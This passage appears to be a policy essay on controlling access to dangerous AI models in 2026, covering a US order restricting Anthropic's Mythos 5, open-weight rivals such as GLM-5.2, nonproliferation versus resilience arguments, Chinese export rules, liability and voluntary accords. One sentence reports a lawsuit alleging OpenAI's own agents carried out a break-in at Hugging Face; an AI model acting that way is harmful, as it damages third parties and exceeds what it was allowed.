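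Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen showed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him on "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed, without any published order, to offer its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first.

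So a government can cut off a closed model within hours, even worldwide, but it had much less power over the model that appeared four days later.

### Did GLM-5.2 make the order pointless?

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The trade press uses the first date as the release date, and CAISI uses the second. For control, the date that matters is 16 June, because Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model before then.

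Sivesind claims that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding flaws. The main evidence is a test by the security company Semgrep on a single type of flaw, which lets a website's user open someone else's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a tool finds with how often its reports are right. The comparison was with Claude Code, which scored 32 to 37%, not with Mythos. In CAISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, not Mythos.

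The order therefore kept from foreign users something they could not download in June, but it would not have done so for long. On 28 August, 77 days after Lutnick's letter, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to the April version of Mythos.

Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. In the official explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick instead cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had by then agreed to further safeguards. The shutdown was also hurting American customers, which was a reason to end it regardless of what Z.ai did.

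The episode does show a weakness in restricting closed models. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The order could have pushed some customers to run GLM-5.2 on private hardware, where nobody would have monitored them or kept such records.

### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should prevent dangerous models from spreading for much longer than 18 days. They reason that some people want to kill on a large scale, and that AI may soon make it much easier for them to build biological weapons or attack power grids. A single success could be catastrophic, and society can't yet reliably stop such attacks. They therefore want governments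 to treat dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips and make developers guard their weights against theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts nearly all of this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She rejects only the conclusion that access should be controlled indefinitely. Her objection depends on a distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Those always need enormous computing clusters, so the government has only a few companies to watch. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Once one developer achieves that ability, others can reproduce it ever more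 cheaply.

Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop at first, and that the cost falls by three-quarters each year. After *t* years it is

$1 billion / 4^t

That is $62.5 million after two years and about $1 million after five. A government that began by inspecting a few companies would end up inspecting start-ups and university departments. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land has to be scrutinized because soil contains traces of uranium.

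The same problem affects laws with thresholds based on computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk even if it publishes the weights. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less computing. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, but to do so it has to find out what they can do.

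### Making use of the delay

Toner proposes that governments use the adaptation buffer to prepare for the capabilities attackers will soon have. For hacking, that buffer is four to seven months by AISI's figures. She would start before a capability first appears, once tests show it is coming. Her examples include helping utilities rework their security, planning for recovery after a major attack, stockpiling protective equipment and improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

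A longer buffer helps, but so does quicker preparation. Imagine that half of all hospitals install an important protection within six months, half of the rest in the next six months, and so on. The share with protection when attackers get the capability is then:

| | Buffer of 5 months | Buffer of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of hospitals install it every 6 months | 44% | 65% |
| Half of hospitals install it every 3 months | 69% | 88% |

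In this example, a law that doubles the speed of installation achieves slightly more than one that delays the capability by four months. Since the two also work well together, Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous models.

Some supporters of nonproliferation reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers, so governments should protect that lead. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but only if someone uses the better models for defence. The harder objection is that some defences take years to build. If a new vaccine takes two years and the buffer lasts six months, people will be unprotected for eighteen months, however well the government uses the buffer. Toner concedes that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast or if someone discovers how to make models that are already public much better at hacking.

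The two sides may disagree less than it seems. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, many of them say they want a delay of a year or two. A temporary delay needs much less surveillance than permanent denial, and it is most useful in biology, where preparing takes longest.

### How far would restrictions have to go?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that governments will struggle to stop at modest restrictions. If other developers can match a dangerous model within months, a government determined to deny access will have to restrict open weights too, then perhaps access to closed models and the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

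Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and avoids the normal lawmaking process. The June order fits all three criteria fairly well. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

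Such a statute could also answer their challenge. Congress could require tests only for specified dangers, set a maximum delay, let developers appeal, and make the power expire unless Congress renews it. These limits would make it harder for officials to extend the controls quietly, though they would not make the controls effective against models from other countries.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation is brittle. If society relies on keeping models scarce and has few other defences, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could expose everyone at once.

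### What export controls can reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious thing to control because they are physical goods from a few suppliers. Toner thinks chip controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many organisations can build the clusters needed to train frontier models. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities scarce.

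Unpublished weights are another possible chokepoint, because a thief or a foreign buyer has to get them from the developer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have barred companies from exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models to countries such as China and Russia. The rule exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes, and the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. An export licence makes no difference to a file that anyone can already download, so to restrict open weights the government would have to control publication itself, including publication for Americans.

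Just Security objects that applying export controls to open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. It adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Regulating weights may also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

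The United States had a similar dispute over encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the government used export controls against encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. This precedent is a good reason to be careful about licensing software, but it is less useful as a guide to the danger. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a hacking model can help them break into other people's systems.

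Controls can also get in the way of safety. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. The June order shows one way this could happen with AI. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, and a company can't easily repair a model's guardrails if some of its experts aren't allowed to use the model.

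### China has not decided

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more influence over what people can download than the American government does. In August 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster) argued that the Chinese government had not settled how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers from the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider either an unacceptable risk.

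Open releases bring China customers, goodwill and a way to undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts that China will stop releasing open models out of fear of dissidents, because the state watches online activity so closely that it could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise a revolt. He thinks hacking attacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason to stop.

Two months later, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. The proposal appeared in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice dated 16 October. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The public could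 comment until 15 November, but a requirement to register before exporting any of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

The draft covers models that companies install abroad but not access through a developer's online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lutnick's order, by contrast, applied to that kind of online access.

The rules also exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release, so GLM-5.3 remains available. Their effect on future weights is less clear. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the two companies had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". This suggests that companies now need clearance to publish, and that the government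 is willing to give it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the registration duty had begun.

Even a complete Chinese ban might not add much time. On Raschka's December figures, the lag would have been about three months longer without any Chinese models. Those months could be valuable to defenders, but they would still need to put defences in place.

### Making developers pay or promise

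Unlike a licence, liability has a court judge the developer's decision after the damage. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The case concerns OpenAI's own agents rather than misuse by a customer, but a ruling on how much care a developer owes the public could influence later cases about customer misuse.

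A victim of misuse would have a harder case to prove against the developer. Courts often hold that a careless company is not responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless it should have foreseen the crime. The victim would also have to show which model the attacker used, which may be impossible if it ran on a private machine. But nobody would need to find or recall the copies, because if publishing the weights was the careless act, the developer can be liable for it however many copies exist.

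Liability deters only companies that have enough to lose. Suppose publishing a model would earn a start-up $10 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the start-up should not publish. But if the start-up is worth only $500 million, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million and publishing is still profitable. A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check models before publication. Neither liability nor mandatory insurance would have much effect on a foreign developer with no property in the country where the victim sues.

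The federal government has mostly relied on promises. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. On 29 September, several companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported the first firm dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

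The main weakness of earlier promises by single companies was that it was hard to notice when they were broken. The accord's deadlines and auditors make this easier, but it has no penalty for a company that leaves. Its six companies do not include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer. Auditors can examine how Meta or Nvidia decides to publish a model, but not what other people do with it afterwards.

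### Hosts, users and suppliers

Even when a large model's weights are public, many people prefer to pay a company to run it for them, and that company can monitor their use. The day after the weights of GLM-5.2 appeared, Willison found nine companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The law could require such hosts to verify their customers and keep records, much as banks do. This would restore some of the monitoring people escape by leaving closed models, but it would also expose dissidents who use open models for privacy.

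Libraries such as Hugging Face can remove a model file when a court or regulator tells them to. This would inconvenience casual users, especially if the model is very large. The full GLM-5.2 is 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison, and takes about 34 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. But people who already have a copy can share it elsewhere, as Civitai's users did with their models of real people.

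Criminal law applies to an attacker whichever model they use. The developer has no logs when an attacker runs a private copy, but police can still follow payments, search the victim's records and seize the attacker's computer. Legislators can also make preparation a crime without banning possession. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already forbids making, supplying or obtaining a tool intending it to be used for hacking. Prosecutors could probably apply it to a model that someone had prepared for attacks, but not to one modified for harmless reasons. None of this helps much if the attacker lives in a country that refuses to cooperate.

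In biology, the law can regulate the equipment and living material an attacker would need, which can't be downloaded. An attacker would usually have to buy at least some of it from an identifiable business. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders, controls on access to dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get past these checks with AI's help. The United States still has no general legal requirement to screen DNA orders. Such a requirement would apply equally to customers using a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

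### Who pays for resilience?

Hacking requires few special materials, so preventing it depends more on securing the targets. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society dealt with earlier computer worms by improving software, rewarding people who reported flaws and installing fixes sooner, without restricting access to computers. They accept that the transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

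Better security often requires a law, because the organisation that could prevent an attack bears only part of the attack's cost. Suppose an attack would cost a clinic $100,000 and its patients another $400,000, and $30,000 of new equipment would reduce the chance of an attack by ten percentage points. The equipment would save the clinic only $10,000 on average, so the clinic doesn't buy it, although it would save the clinic and its patients a combined $50,000. The state can require the purchase or pay for it.

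In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change Healthcare system that did not require a second proof of identity. The company processes payments for much of American medicine, and hospitals and pharmacies that had nothing to do with this mistake struggled for weeks to get paid.

Some legal duties already exist. Since April 2024, companies selling internet-connected consumer devices in Britain have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords and state how long they will provide security updates. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told civilian federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were already exploiting, usually within two weeks if the flaw was new. It could not impose this deadline on a private hospital. Two weeks may also be too long now, since attacks on PHP began before the fix was available.

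A legal duty achieves little if the organisation can't afford to comply. In 2021 Congress provided $1 billion over four years to improve the cybersecurity of state and local governments. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so an equal split would have given each less than $3,000 a year, which would not pay for one security specialist.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, and call the policy response so far "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government currently does none of these well. The president, by contrast, can restrict a company with a single order. This is a serious problem for their position, because if Congress does not act, resilience may come too late even if it is the better policy.

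Supporters of resilience count it as an advantage that the approach imposes no costs on AI companies. Hospitals, schools and taxpayers pay instead, although they did not create the new danger. A levy on AI sales could shift some of the cost to developers, including foreign ones that sell to American customers, but it would raise nothing from models that people download for free.
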